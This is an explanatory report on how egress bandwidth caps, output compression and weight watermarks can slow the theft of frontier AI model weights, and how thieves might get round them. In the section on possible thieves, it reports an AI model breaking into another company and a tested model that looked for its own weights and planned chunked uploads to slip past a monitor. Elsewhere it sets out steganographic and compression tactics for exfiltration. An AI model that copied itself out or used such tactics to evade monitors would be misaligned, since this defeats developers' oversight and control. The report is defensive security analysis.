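# Egress limits and bandwidth controls against the theft of AI model weights

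## Why the size of model weights can help protect them

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave a protected machine, network or site. Such a limit does little to protect most secrets, because most secrets are small. The weights of a frontier AI model, the learned numbers that make up one of the most capable models of its day, are an exception. They fill hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes, while the text of one answer from the model fills a few kilobytes. A developer can therefore leave enough room for the text and still make it slow to exfiltrate the weights, that is, to copy them out of the protected system without authorisation.

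### Weights, and what a copy allows

A language model is a very long calculation that turns one piece of text into another. Engineers fix the structure of the calculation, called the architecture, before training begins. Training then adjusts the numbers that the calculation uses, which are called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge.

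A model's weights contain nearly everything about it that was expensive to produce. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to reproduce such a model without stealing it must pay for the computing power again and find the training data and algorithmic improvements. A thief who has the weights still needs the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and hardware to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word).

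The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests, keep records and ban accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. The same is true of a stolen model. The developer cannot recall it either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

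For this reason, companies with closed models sell access to them and keep the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only with its partner Microsoft. According to the statement, outsiders used its most capable models through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests and returns answers.

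### What enters and leaves the data centre

Inference is the process of running a trained model to answer a request, and an inference server is the machine that holds the weights and does this work. An API server receives the user's prompt and passes it to the inference server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that follow. The inference server processes the whole prompt in a single parallel pass, then generates the answer one token at a time. At each step, it uses the weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one with a pseudorandom draw, and appends it to the text. It repeats this until it reaches a stop symbol or a length limit. The API server then returns the finished text to the user.

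A model uses its weights to compute every token, but only the chosen tokens have to leave the machine. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) counts each token as no more than about 17 bits, since it is one choice from a vocabulary of about 100,000. A thousand-token answer therefore needs roughly two kilobytes.

Traffic into the site includes prompts, the documents users attach, and software packages. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 post from Redwood Research, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that a model plausibly reads many more tokens than it writes, and that nobody needs the prompt sent back. The outbound traffic consists of the model's answers and a small amount of other data, such as traffic from administrators' remote logins.

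### The argument

A thief has to move most or all of the weights through a connection meant to carry text. The defender can cap outgoing traffic a little above what users' answers require, which barely affects those users but limits the thief. The time the theft takes is the size of the weights divided by the rate at which the thief can send them. That rate is lower than the cap because real answers already use most of the permitted traffic, and users could notice and complain if the thief displaced or corrupted those answers.

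A slower theft gives the defender more time to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a fixed probability of detection for each day the thief is active, so every additional day of copying lowers the chance of finishing unseen. According to Rinberg and colleagues (2025), a very fast theft is over before any human can intervene, one that lasts days or weeks leaves time for an incident-response team to act, and one that takes months or years may finish only after the model has lost its value. In their example of a fast theft, 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights at the same moment. No single machine sends much, so a limit on each machine has to be combined with a limit on the whole site.

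This approach appeals to defenders because it can work even after an intruder has broken in. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its first egress bandwidth controls in May 2025 and described them as preliminary. According to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company hopes to reach rate limits so low that even an attacker who had already compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected.

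The weakest step in the argument is the claim that useful outputs are small. It holds for a single answer but much less well for all the answers from a popular service combined. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a thief who could use all the outgoing traffic of a busy site would have a one-terabyte model in about a day. A cap set just above that traffic therefore adds little delay by itself, and the rest has to come from shrinking the legitimate output or making most of it unusable to the thief.

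Greenblatt considered the same question over a model's whole life. He reasoned that a developer expecting its best model to generate far more tokens than it was trained on would do better to spend more on training a stronger model. Under the scaling rule he used, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. He concluded that the lifetime output of a developer's most powerful model would probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and might be close to their size. If the output were small enough, the developer could set an egress budget, a cap on total outgoing data, below the size of the weights. An intruder with complete control of the inference servers would then exhaust the budget before copying the whole model. Greenblatt called the ratio of output to parameters the main uncertainty in his proposal. He expected it to be higher, and so less favourable,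 for cheaper models, which companies train to serve at very high volume.

### Secrets that no cap can hold

Egress limits can't protect emails or source code in the same way, and Greenblatt gave these as examples of what defenders usually have to protect. A few kilobytes of a dissident's correspondence can be ruinous if stolen, and a password is only one line. Any connection fast enough for ordinary work can transmit that much data in moments.

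RAND judged a model's architecture harder to secure than its weights, because it is so much smaller that an engineer can memorize it, and because many more employees need to know it. Algorithmic insights, the techniques that make one developer's systems better than another's, are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them.

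Attackers can also steal access to a model without taking its weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports on a decoy that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. Criminals sent it instructions for an automated hacking agent, expecting a live model to plan break-ins while its owner paid the bill. Others tried stolen API keys on it. Such attacks need only the bandwidth of an ordinary customer, so an egress limit does not stop them. Greenblatt listed a related weakness of his proposal, which is that hackers inside the data centre could run the model there, unmonitored, without removing it. He thought this considerably less bad than losing the weights, and the owner of a hijacked server can still shut it down.

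### Where the idea came from

RAND's 2024 final report on securing model weights lists the size of frontier models among its technical assumptions and notes that this size makes copying or theft "easier to monitor or prevent". It also describes a practical arrangement in which a developer's own researchers could send code and data freely into a server that holds the weights, while the return channel would be limited to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, about 3.5 gigabytes could leave the server in a year, or roughly a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model.

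Greenblatt's post, published between the two reports, turned the observation into a proposal, with an estimate of lifetime output, a method for compressing answers and a sketch of the building. He expected that security people already knew the general idea. He said that he was not a security expert and had written the post in about four hours, after 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion. He gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could, at fairly low cost, force attackers to defeat the data centre's physical security to get the weights, and about a 60% chance that compressing and restricting outputs would at least be a useful line of defence.

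The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about limits on output rate. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly disrupt legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming that use. Part of the disagreement is presumably about which systems the limits would apply to, since a research server with a handful of users can operate under a far tighter cap than a public chatbot.

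### What has to be true

The argument assumes a powerful attacker. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who has already broken into the inference server and can read the unencrypted weights. Rinberg and colleagues assume the attacker can also write every outgoing message and send any prompt from outside. The defense also depends on several conditions.

- **The intruder does not control the device that enforces the cap.** If the inference server counted its own traffic, whoever took over the server could falsify the count. The limit has to sit on separate equipment. Greenblatt suggested several independent monitors on the same cable, and a cable physically incapable of a high upload rate in case all of them failed.
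- **Nobody carries the weights out by hand.** A portable drive defeats any network limit, so Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their model. Greenblatt pictured a data centre with one entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves.
- **The defender has counted every outbound path.** A second, less protected copy of the weights, a backup or a developer's laptop with its own connection would each make the cap irrelevant. So could a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, such as the timing of messages. Rinberg and colleagues assume such channels away, and say so.
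- **The thief needs most of the data.** Brown and colleagues treat a partial copy as far less valuable than a full one. RAND was more cautious: a quarter of the weights might already confer dangerous capabilities in some designs, and a thief can also store each number less precisely. It advised defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one.

These conditions are demanding, but a defender can check most of them by inspecting cables, doors and a list of copies, which is easier than proving that a large body of software has no exploitable flaw.

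### The possible thieves

How well the conditions hold depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers by resources and defines a security level (SL) for each group. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of the leading state-backed groups, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the few most capable states.

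Criminals usually work remotely and have to use the network, where a cap works best. Insiders are harder to stop, since an employee may know of a forgotten copy or have a legitimate reason to be near the machines, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A state can recruit such an insider or tamper with equipment before delivery, which could compromise the device that enforces the cap.

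The intruder may also be an AI system. Greenblatt had this case in mind as well as human misuse, and it has since become less hypothetical. In July 2026, a model under test at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face on its own, which Hugging Face's chief executive called unprecedented in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). The model did not copy itself out. A transcript in *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how a model's surroundings influence its behaviour, comes closer to weight theft. In a test setting, a model searched for the file that held its own weights after an attempt through the code-hosting site GitHub had failed. It found three alert reports and no weights. Its backup plan was to split the file into chunks and distribute the uploads, which might get past a monitor that looks for single large transfers but would not change the total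 number of outgoing bytes.

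## How long it takes to copy a model over a network

Four quantities determine how long a thief needs to copy a model out of a data centre:

time = model size / (compression factor × outbound rate × usable share)

The compression factor is the original size of the weights divided by their size after the thief shrinks them, so a factor of 16 leaves one sixteenth of the data to send. The outbound rate is the amount of data that may leave in a given time. The usable share is the fraction of this traffic that the thief can use to carry stolen data, which is rarely all of it.

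Engineers usually give file sizes in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. A one-terabyte file is therefore 8 trillion bits and takes 8,000 seconds, not 1,000, to cross a link of one gigabit per second. A model's size is its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at 16 bits each, one terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits, so the amount of data a thief has to move depends on the storage format as well as the parameter count.

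With no compression and the whole link at the thief's disposal, one terabyte takes this long:

| Outbound rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

At 400 kilobytes an hour, the rate in RAND's example of a research server, copying the same file would take about 285 years. Copying takes ten times as long if the model is ten times larger, or if the thief can use only a tenth of the link. Compressing the model to a tenth of its size would offset either change.

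### How large frontier models are

Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts. The most direct statement about size comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which lists egress bandwidth controls first among the company's notable security measures and says they slow the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights". Anthropic used the same phrase in its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The phrase implies at least two terabytes, but the company did not say which model it meant or how many bits it used per parameter.

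Other figures are guesses or second-hand. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a forum post accompanying his paper on compression, Rinberg (2026) took one terabyte as a rough size for a frontier model. A commenter replied that Elon Musk had put his company xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 at 3 trillion parameters each and the coming Grok-5 at 6 trillion. At 4 to 8 bits per parameter, the older models would each be 1.5 to 3 terabytes and Grok-5 would be 3 to 6. Brown and colleagues assume that a model similar to GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. The commenter's range of 1 to 10 terabytes covers all of these, though Anthropic's wording makes the bottom of the range less likely for the largest models.

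### How much text leaves each day

Companies publish more about traffic, but they usually count the tokens a model reads together with those it writes, and only the latter have to be sent out. OpenAI (2025) reported at its October developer conference that its API platform processed 6 billion tokens a minute. OpenAI put the figure at more than 15 billion, or about 21.6 trillion a day, in a funding announcement that The Stack dates to March 31, 2026. This apparently excludes the ChatGPT app, which has more than 900 million weekly users.

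The share of tokens that are output has to be estimated from other sources. The commenter on Rinberg's post suggested 10%, based on numbers from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Rinberg had collected figures from about 20 colleagues in AI safety and found that their API calls and agents took in roughly 20 times as much data as they sent out, which suggests an output share of about 5%. At 10%, OpenAI's API would output about 2.2 trillion tokens a day. These would take up 4.3 terabytes if stored as token numbers of two bytes each, and more than twice that as ordinary text.

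Rinberg estimated OpenAI's output at one terabyte a day, but he made an arithmetic error. He started from OpenRouter's 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or a trillion a day, and converted them at two bytes per token into about 500 gigabytes, when the correct figure is two terabytes. If the rest of his reasoning holds (at most half the tokens are output, and OpenAI produces about four times as much as OpenRouter), OpenAI's output is four terabytes a day. This is close to the estimate from OpenAI's own count, although the two are based on different output shares. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take six hours instead of a day. Rinberg warned that his numbers were not exact and asked readers for better ones.

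However, a cap applies to a single site, and a company spreads its traffic over many. For Google, the commenter started from about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025, assumed 10% were output and guessed that they were spread over ten data centres, which gives 700 gigabytes per centre per day. Google's traffic had doubled in the previous two months, and extending that pace for another eight months multiplied the figure by 16, to about 11 terabytes. That growth rate looks steep, since OpenAI's API traffic grew only two and a half times between October 2025 and the end of March 2026. At OpenAI's pace, the Google figure would be nearer 2.5 terabytes. The commenter settled on 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data centre per day, and Rinberg largely agreed. The number of data centres is the least supported part of the estimate, and nobody outside the companies can check it.

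One terabyte a day is an average rate of only 93 megabits per second, and ten terabytes a day would fit through a single gigabit link. A site's legitimate text therefore uses little of its network's capacity, so a cap can remove most of the fast routes in the table without affecting users. But a day's text is still substantial compared with the size of the weights. If both the model and the daily output are between 1 and 10 terabytes, a thief using the entire output channel needs between 2.4 hours and 10 days to copy the model.

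The same division gives much shorter times for small sets of weights. Some organisations run a public model on their own machines and add a private LoRA, a set of extra weights that adapts the model to their work. Rinberg estimated the size of a LoRA at 10 to 200 megabytes and his colleagues' combined output at about 0.7 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief could copy the LoRA out in about 20 minutes to 7 hours.

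### Output over a model's whole life

Greenblatt's proposal of a total egress budget depends instead on how the weights compare in size with everything the model will ever write. In his Redwood Research post, he argues that heavy expected use justifies training a stronger model, so as a rough limit, a company's best model would probably process at most ten to a hundred times its training tokens, and perhaps fewer than it was trained on.

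Under the Chinchilla scaling rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the upper limit becomes 200 to 2,000 tokens processed per parameter. If the model generates one in ten of those tokens, it generates 20 to 200 per parameter. A token ID takes about 17 bits and a parameter commonly takes 16, so this is also roughly the ratio of output data to weights. Mixture-of-experts models tend to have a lower ratio, which helps the defender, because they use only some of their parameters on each token and so tend to have more parameters for the same training compute.

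Greenblatt estimated the size of a hypothetical GPT-6 by supposing that GPT-4's weights fill one terabyte when compressed and that each generation uses 100 times the computing power of the one before, with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. GPT-6's weights would then fill 100 terabytes. He compared this with the model's output, supposing that it writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10^14 tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, the rate he hoped compression might reach, the books would fill 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. Without that compression, they would fill about 1,700 terabytes, 17 times the size of the weights.

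Greenblatt later added a check based on real traffic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Greenblatt attributed a tenth of this to GPT-4, assumed tenfold growth with each generation, and estimated that GPT-6 would generate 2 × 10^14 tokens over six months.

Traffic has since grown about as fast as he supposed. At the 2025 conference, Altman compared the 6 billion tokens a minute with the 2023 level. The transcript on Coconote gives that level as 300 million, and *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) gives it as 200 million. The API figure for March 2026 is 50 or 75 times the 2023 level, depending on the source. Altman's 100 billion words a day are about 130 billion output tokens. If 10% of API tokens are output, the API alone produced about 16 times as many a day two years later. Six months at the March 2026 rate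 would produce nearly 4 × 10^14 output tokens, which is between Greenblatt's two figures for GPT-6.

Current estimates put the weights at 1 to 10 terabytes, far below the 100 terabytes Greenblatt assumed. He noted that he was ignoring gains in algorithmic efficiency, which could make the model considerably smaller. At two bytes per token, six months of OpenAI's API output fills close to 800 terabytes, or 80 to 800 times the size of the weights. Even at 0.1 bits per token, it would fill about 5 terabytes, roughly the size of the model.

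This comparison overstates the problem in one respect, because it counts traffic from every model on the API, while the argument concerns only the most capable one. If the top model produced a tenth of the total, its output would be 8 to 80 times the size of its weights. That ratio is within the "few orders of magnitude" that Greenblatt allowed, but it rules out the more optimistic version of the argument, in which output and weights are about equal in size before any compression. The developer would have to compress the model's answers by a factor of 8 to 80 for a budget the size of the weights to last six months, and by more to allow for a longer service life or a safety margin.

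### A thief who hides data in ordinary answers

So far, the thief could use the whole output channel. Brown and colleagues describe a thief who controls the inference server, but whose outgoing traffic is inspected by a defender. This thief opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them, a form of steganography. In the formula, the outbound rate becomes the number of accounts multiplied by the data each receives per day, and the usable share becomes the fraction of each answer that can hold hidden bits.

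For a text service they assume that the average user receives 10 pages a day, each of 500 words. At six characters per word, including the space, this is 240,000 bits. They give the thief up to 200,000 accounts and a usable share of at most 0.1. The model of 1.8 trillion parameters contains 2.88 × 10^13 bits, so the time at those upper limits is

2.88 × 10^13 / (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days,

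or more than 16 years. Brown and colleagues also assume a compression factor of 32, which they call extreme, and this brings the time down to 188 days. (Their paper writes the factor as 1/32 and multiplies by it, which amounts to the same thing.) They repeat the estimate for users who also receive images, voice and, in a hypothetical future service, live video. Their inputs give these times:

| Daily output per account | Bits per account | Uncompressed | Compression factor 32 |
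|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 12.2 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.24 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output affects the result more than anything else in the table. A single 1.5-megabyte image holds 50 times as many bits as a day's text, and going from text to video changes the result by a factor of more than 38,000. The richer formats help the thief only if the machine with the weights can send data at the rate those formats require. Brown and colleagues point out that a developer can keep the language model on separate servers from the ones that assemble images, sound and video for users, which limits the thief to the bandwidth of the language model's own output.

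Their text-only figure of 6,000 days is far longer than Rinberg's one day, although the two start from similar traffic, because Rinberg's worst case lets the thief use every bit of output. The 6,000-day figure assumes 100 million daily users, who would together receive three terabytes of text a day. The thief's accounts make up 0.2% of those users and can hide data in a tenth of what they receive, so only one bit in 5,000 of the site's output carries stolen weights.

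Other intruders fall in between. A commenter on Rinberg's post objected that customers would notice if every request failed for 24 hours, and that the thief's real allowance depends on how much spare capacity the developer leaves for busy periods. Suppose a site sends an average of one terabyte a day and its cap is 1.5 terabytes. A thief who used all the spare capacity could send half a terabyte a day without displacing any answers to customers, and would have a one-terabyte model in two days unless someone inspected the traffic. The usable share could therefore range from one part in 5,000 to a third of the cap or more, which is a far wider uncertainty than that about the model's size.

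Several of the inputs have little evidence behind them. Brown and colleagues base the figure of 200,000 accounts on the assumption that fake users would be easily noticed if they made up more than 0.2% of the total, but they cite no data for this. With 2,000 accounts, the compressed text-only theft takes 51 years. Brown and colleagues also concede that their model does not account for how greater activity raises the chance of detection. In the model, a thief with 200,000 accounts therefore runs the same daily risk as one with 200, which makes the larger operation look better than it would be.

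The amount of text the average user receives is also uncertain. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by Altman for their figure of 10 pages a day. If it is his statement about 100 billion words a day, dividing by their 100 million users gives 1,000 words each, or two pages, and the 188 days become 940. But a thief could use each account far more heavily than the average user does. According to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), the heaviest user at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, and Altman said the company had found someone who used even more. The 200,000 accounts together receive about 40 billion tokens a month. If a tenth of the heavy user's tokens are output, four such accounts would receive as much as all 200,000, but they would be expensive and much less likely to pass for ordinary customers.

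The usable share of 0.1 is an upper limit for text. It comes from work on text steganography that hid up to five bits in a word, compared with the 40 bits a five-letter word takes up. Brown and colleagues use the same value for images, sound and video for simplicity, but note that hiding data in them may be easier. The lower rows of the table could therefore overestimate or underestimate how long copying takes.

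## How far stolen weights can be shrunk

Compressing the weights by a factor of 32 shortens a theft as much as raising the egress cap 32-fold would. Whether a thief can compress them that far depends on how much damage to the model the thief will accept and how much computing power the thief has to repair it afterwards.

### Compression without loss

Most recent language models store their weights in a 16-bit format called BFloat16. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number as a power of two, and seven hold the mantissa, which supplies the digits. Eight bits allow 256 different exponents, but Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* that the models they examined use only about 40 of them, and that a few are much more common than the rest. Each 8-bit exponent therefore carries only about 2.6 bits of information. Signs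 and mantissas are spread almost evenly over their possible values, so compressing them saves almost nothing.

Huffman coding uses this imbalance by giving short codes to common exponents and long codes to rare ones. In theory, a weight then needs 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits, and in practice Zhang and colleagues needed about 11. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, shrank from 812 to 551 gigabytes. The other models they tried shrank to 68 to 72% of their original size, and unpacking restored every bit.

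The compression factor is only about 1.4 or 1.5, but the model loses no quality. Zhang and colleagues put much of their work into unpacking the weights fast enough to run the model from the compressed file. A thief who only wants to move the file does not need that speed. The saving is specific to 16-bit storage. One common 8-bit format has only four exponent bits, which leaves less to remove.

### Fewer bits for each weight

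Quantization rounds each weight to a coarser value that needs fewer bits, and nobody can recover the exact original afterwards.

Benchmark studies often treat 8-bit storage as nearly harmless. Zhang and colleagues dispute this, though they have some interest in doing so because they developed a lossless method. They cite human ratings of Llama-3.1-405B on coding tasks, where the 16-bit version scored 1293 and the 8-bit version 1277. If these ratings work like chess ratings, the 16-bit version would win about 52% of direct comparisons. They also cite a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose average score on reasoning tests fell from 48.8% to 44.3%, though the 8-bit rounding there also covered some of the model's working memory. Losses of this size would hardly deter a thief, though they might bother a company with paying customers.

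According to Brown and colleagues, companies commonly serve models compressed by a factor of two or even four, and a thief can shrink such a file less than an uncompressed one. Suppose the thief can reduce any model to 1.15 bits per parameter, the level at which Brown and colleagues report their best-known result. A two-terabyte file at 16 bits per parameter holds a trillion parameters and would shrink to 144 gigabytes, a factor of 14. A file of the same size at 4 bits holds four trillion parameters and would shrink only to 575 gigabytes, a factor of 3.5. A defender therefore needs to know the storage format before applying any published compression factor to a file's size.

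### Compression that the thief repairs later

A company quantizes a model to save memory and computing time on every server that runs it, so the small version has to run quickly and work as it is. Further training could repair a model badly damaged by compression, but the repaired weights generally would no longer fit the compressed format, and the company would be back to a full-sized model. A thief needs the weights to be small only while they cross the network, and can then unpack them to full size and repair the damage with further training on other hardware.

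Brown and colleagues designed their compression method for weight theft. It divides the weights of each layer into small groups and finds a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook. It then replaces each group with a reference to the closest entry. It encodes the difference between the original and the entry in the same way, for up to four passes in all, and uses a scaling factor for each group to reduce the remaining error. To restore the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the codebook and trained them on ordinary text, then on examples of instructions and answers.

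They tested two small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they used AQLM, a leading quantization method for models that must run efficiently. In the table below, the compression factor is 16 divided by the bits per parameter. (The original paper labels its smallest files "low compression", which reverses the usual meaning.)

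| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression factor | MMLU after repair | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% | – |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% | – |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

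The claim of 16-fold compression is based on the result at 1.15 bits, though the exact factor is closer to 14. The same model had done no better than guessing when AQLM compressed it to that size. To check that the repair had not simply taught the model the answers, Brown and colleagues gave random weights the same training. The resulting model scored 25.6%, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

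MMLU probably understates the damage. On ordinary web text, shrinking the smaller model to 1.15 bits raised its log loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, from 3.28 to 3.69. The shrunken model therefore gave the correct token about two thirds of the probability that the original did. For the larger model at 1.52 bits, the figure was about half.

The larger model also lost much more on MMLU. At 1.52 bits per parameter, it scored below the intact 1.5-billion-parameter model. A thief who could choose between the two would have done better to take the smaller model at 1.15 bits, whose file is about a sixth of the size. At 3 bits, the new method had no advantage over AQLM.

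But the smaller model was retrained on a billion tokens to repair the damage from shrinking, and the larger one on only 50 million, about a hundredth as much per parameter. A thief with more computing power could presumably recover more of the larger model's performance, so its scores are not an upper limit.

Brown and colleagues describe a billion tokens as about 0.01% of the data used to train the original model. The share would be larger for many models, because Qwen2-1.5B was trained on an unusually large amount of data for its size, 7 trillion tokens. The repair used two thirds of a token per parameter. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the same repair would take about 3% of the original training computation. If that model had cost $78 million to train, the figure RAND cited for GPT-4, the repair would cost around $2.6 million. A state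 or a large company could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for most criminals.

### From small models to frontier models

The 7-billion-parameter model is less than 1/250 the size of the GPT-4-like model used to estimate copying times. To judge what happens at larger scales, Brown and colleagues measured the average difference between compressed and original weights in models of several sizes. In the Pythia family of research models, this error fell gradually as the models grew. It fell much more sharply between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and in the larger model it stayed very low even when the weights were compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter. Their suggestion that a thief might compress that model 160-fold comes from this result.

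The researchers did not test whether the compressed Llama model could still answer questions or write text, because they lacked the resources for full evaluations. Weight error is a poor substitute because it depends on how large the weights are, so a model with small weights can show a small error even if compression has destroyed most of the information in them. Information theory also gives reason to doubt that the compressed model would still work. If the weights behaved like independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve, even the best possible method, using 0.1 bits per weight, would leave only about 13% less error than replacing every weight with the average. Real weights have some structure, but they would need a great deal of it for 160-fold compression to leave a usable model.

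Tests on much smaller models do not settle the matter. Brown and colleagues did run Pythia-70m after compression and repair, but they put the point at which its quality starts to fall sharply at about 0.1 bits per parameter in one passage and at 0.5 to 0.6 in another.

The evidence therefore directly supports compression by a factor of 5 to 14, at least for small models. The factor of 32 used in the time estimates means half a bit per parameter, which is slightly less than the smallest file in the table uses. The text-only theft that takes 6,000 days without compression would take about three years with a factor of 5.3, 14 months with 13.9, and little more than five weeks with 160. RAND's advice to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one looks reasonable for weights stored at 16 bits. For a model already stored at 4 bits, a tenfold reduction would mean 0.4 bits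 per parameter, and neither Qwen model was tested at that level.

Finding the codebooks for compression also takes computing time and storage at the compromised site, on servers that normally only answer requests. Brown and colleagues note that a defender might detect this, but that a thief could process the weights in small pieces to stay below a detection threshold. Doing so would presumably slow the theft.

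### Changing the weights to hinder a thief

A developer can also alter the weights themselves. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, all on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The first was to make the weights harder to compress. Compression works by finding patterns, so they trained the model further with a penalty on correlations between the rows of each weight matrix:

penalty = sum of Σᵢⱼ² over all pairs of different rows i and j,

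where Σᵢⱼ is the covariance of rows i and j. The penalty pushes the rows to look unrelated, while the usual training objective preserves the model's abilities. After 100 million tokens, the weights were 3 to 10% harder to compress. The measurements were noisy, and the gain was most consistent for the smallest files. A theft that would have taken 100 days would take 110 at best, which is little return for retraining a frontier model.

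The second defense was to keep changing the weights during the theft, an idea that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same model. In an attention layer, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, two matrices W_Q and W_K affect the result only through their product. The defender can choose any invertible matrix O and replace W_K with O·W_K and W_Q with O⁻ᵀ·W_Q, because

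(O⁻ᵀ·W_Q)ᵀ · (O·W_K) = W_Qᵀ · W_K.

The model's answers stay the same even though the individual numbers have changed. If the defender picks a new O at regular intervals and reloads the servers, pieces stolen at different times should no longer fit together.

The scheme is weak because the product in the equation has to stay constant for the model to work, and a thief who has both matrices can calculate it. A standard matrix factorization of the product then gives a common reference to which the thief can align pieces from different intervals. Shlegeris had identified this countermeasure himself. The alignment is incomplete, but Brown and colleagues recovered the function of a single layer with a few dozen steps of training. Recovering every layer at once was much harder. They also tried adding noise to disrupt the factorization, which raised the factorization's error by nearly 50% and reduced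 the model's MMLU performance by 6%, but they expected a sophisticated thief to filter the noise out. They concluded that the scheme is not sufficient on its own.

Their third method was a forensic watermark, a hidden signature that records where and when a particular copy of the weights was in use. They spread a 128-bit message over randomly chosen weights in one layer, with an error-correcting code so it would survive some damage. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. They could still read the whole message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

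Brown and colleagues consider watermarking the most promising of the three because it is cheap and reasonably robust. It does not slow a theft, but it could help a developer prove that a model is stolen and trace the server it came from. The developer would have to examine the stolen weights, which it could not do if a state kept its copy secret. Brown and colleagues did not test the watermark against deliberate removal, and the training it survived was less than 1/800 of the training they used to repair Qwen2-1.5B after compression.

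### Distillation inside the data centre

An intruder could instead steal a smaller model trained to imitate the original. In this technique, called distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of the original, or "teacher." At 4 bits per parameter, a student with 10 billion parameters takes up 5 gigabytes and a teacher with a trillion takes up 500, so under the same egress limit the student could be copied out in a hundredth of the time.

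The difficulty for the intruder is computing time. At 20 tokens per parameter, the student would need 200 billion tokens of training text from the teacher, about a tenth of the earlier estimate for a day's output from OpenAI's entire API. The intruder would also need processors on which to train the student. Brown and colleagues point out that inference servers perform a single, predictable task. A training run looks quite different, and it would take processors away from paying customers or use machines that were expected to be idle. The intruder could spread the work over months, but then there would be more days in which someone might notice. The developer can watch for this by tracking processor time, which an egress limit does not measure.

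### Distillation through the public interface

Anyone who can open an account can distill a model without breaking in. They send prompts, save the answers and train a student model on them elsewhere. Developers reported several very large campaigns of this kind in 2026.

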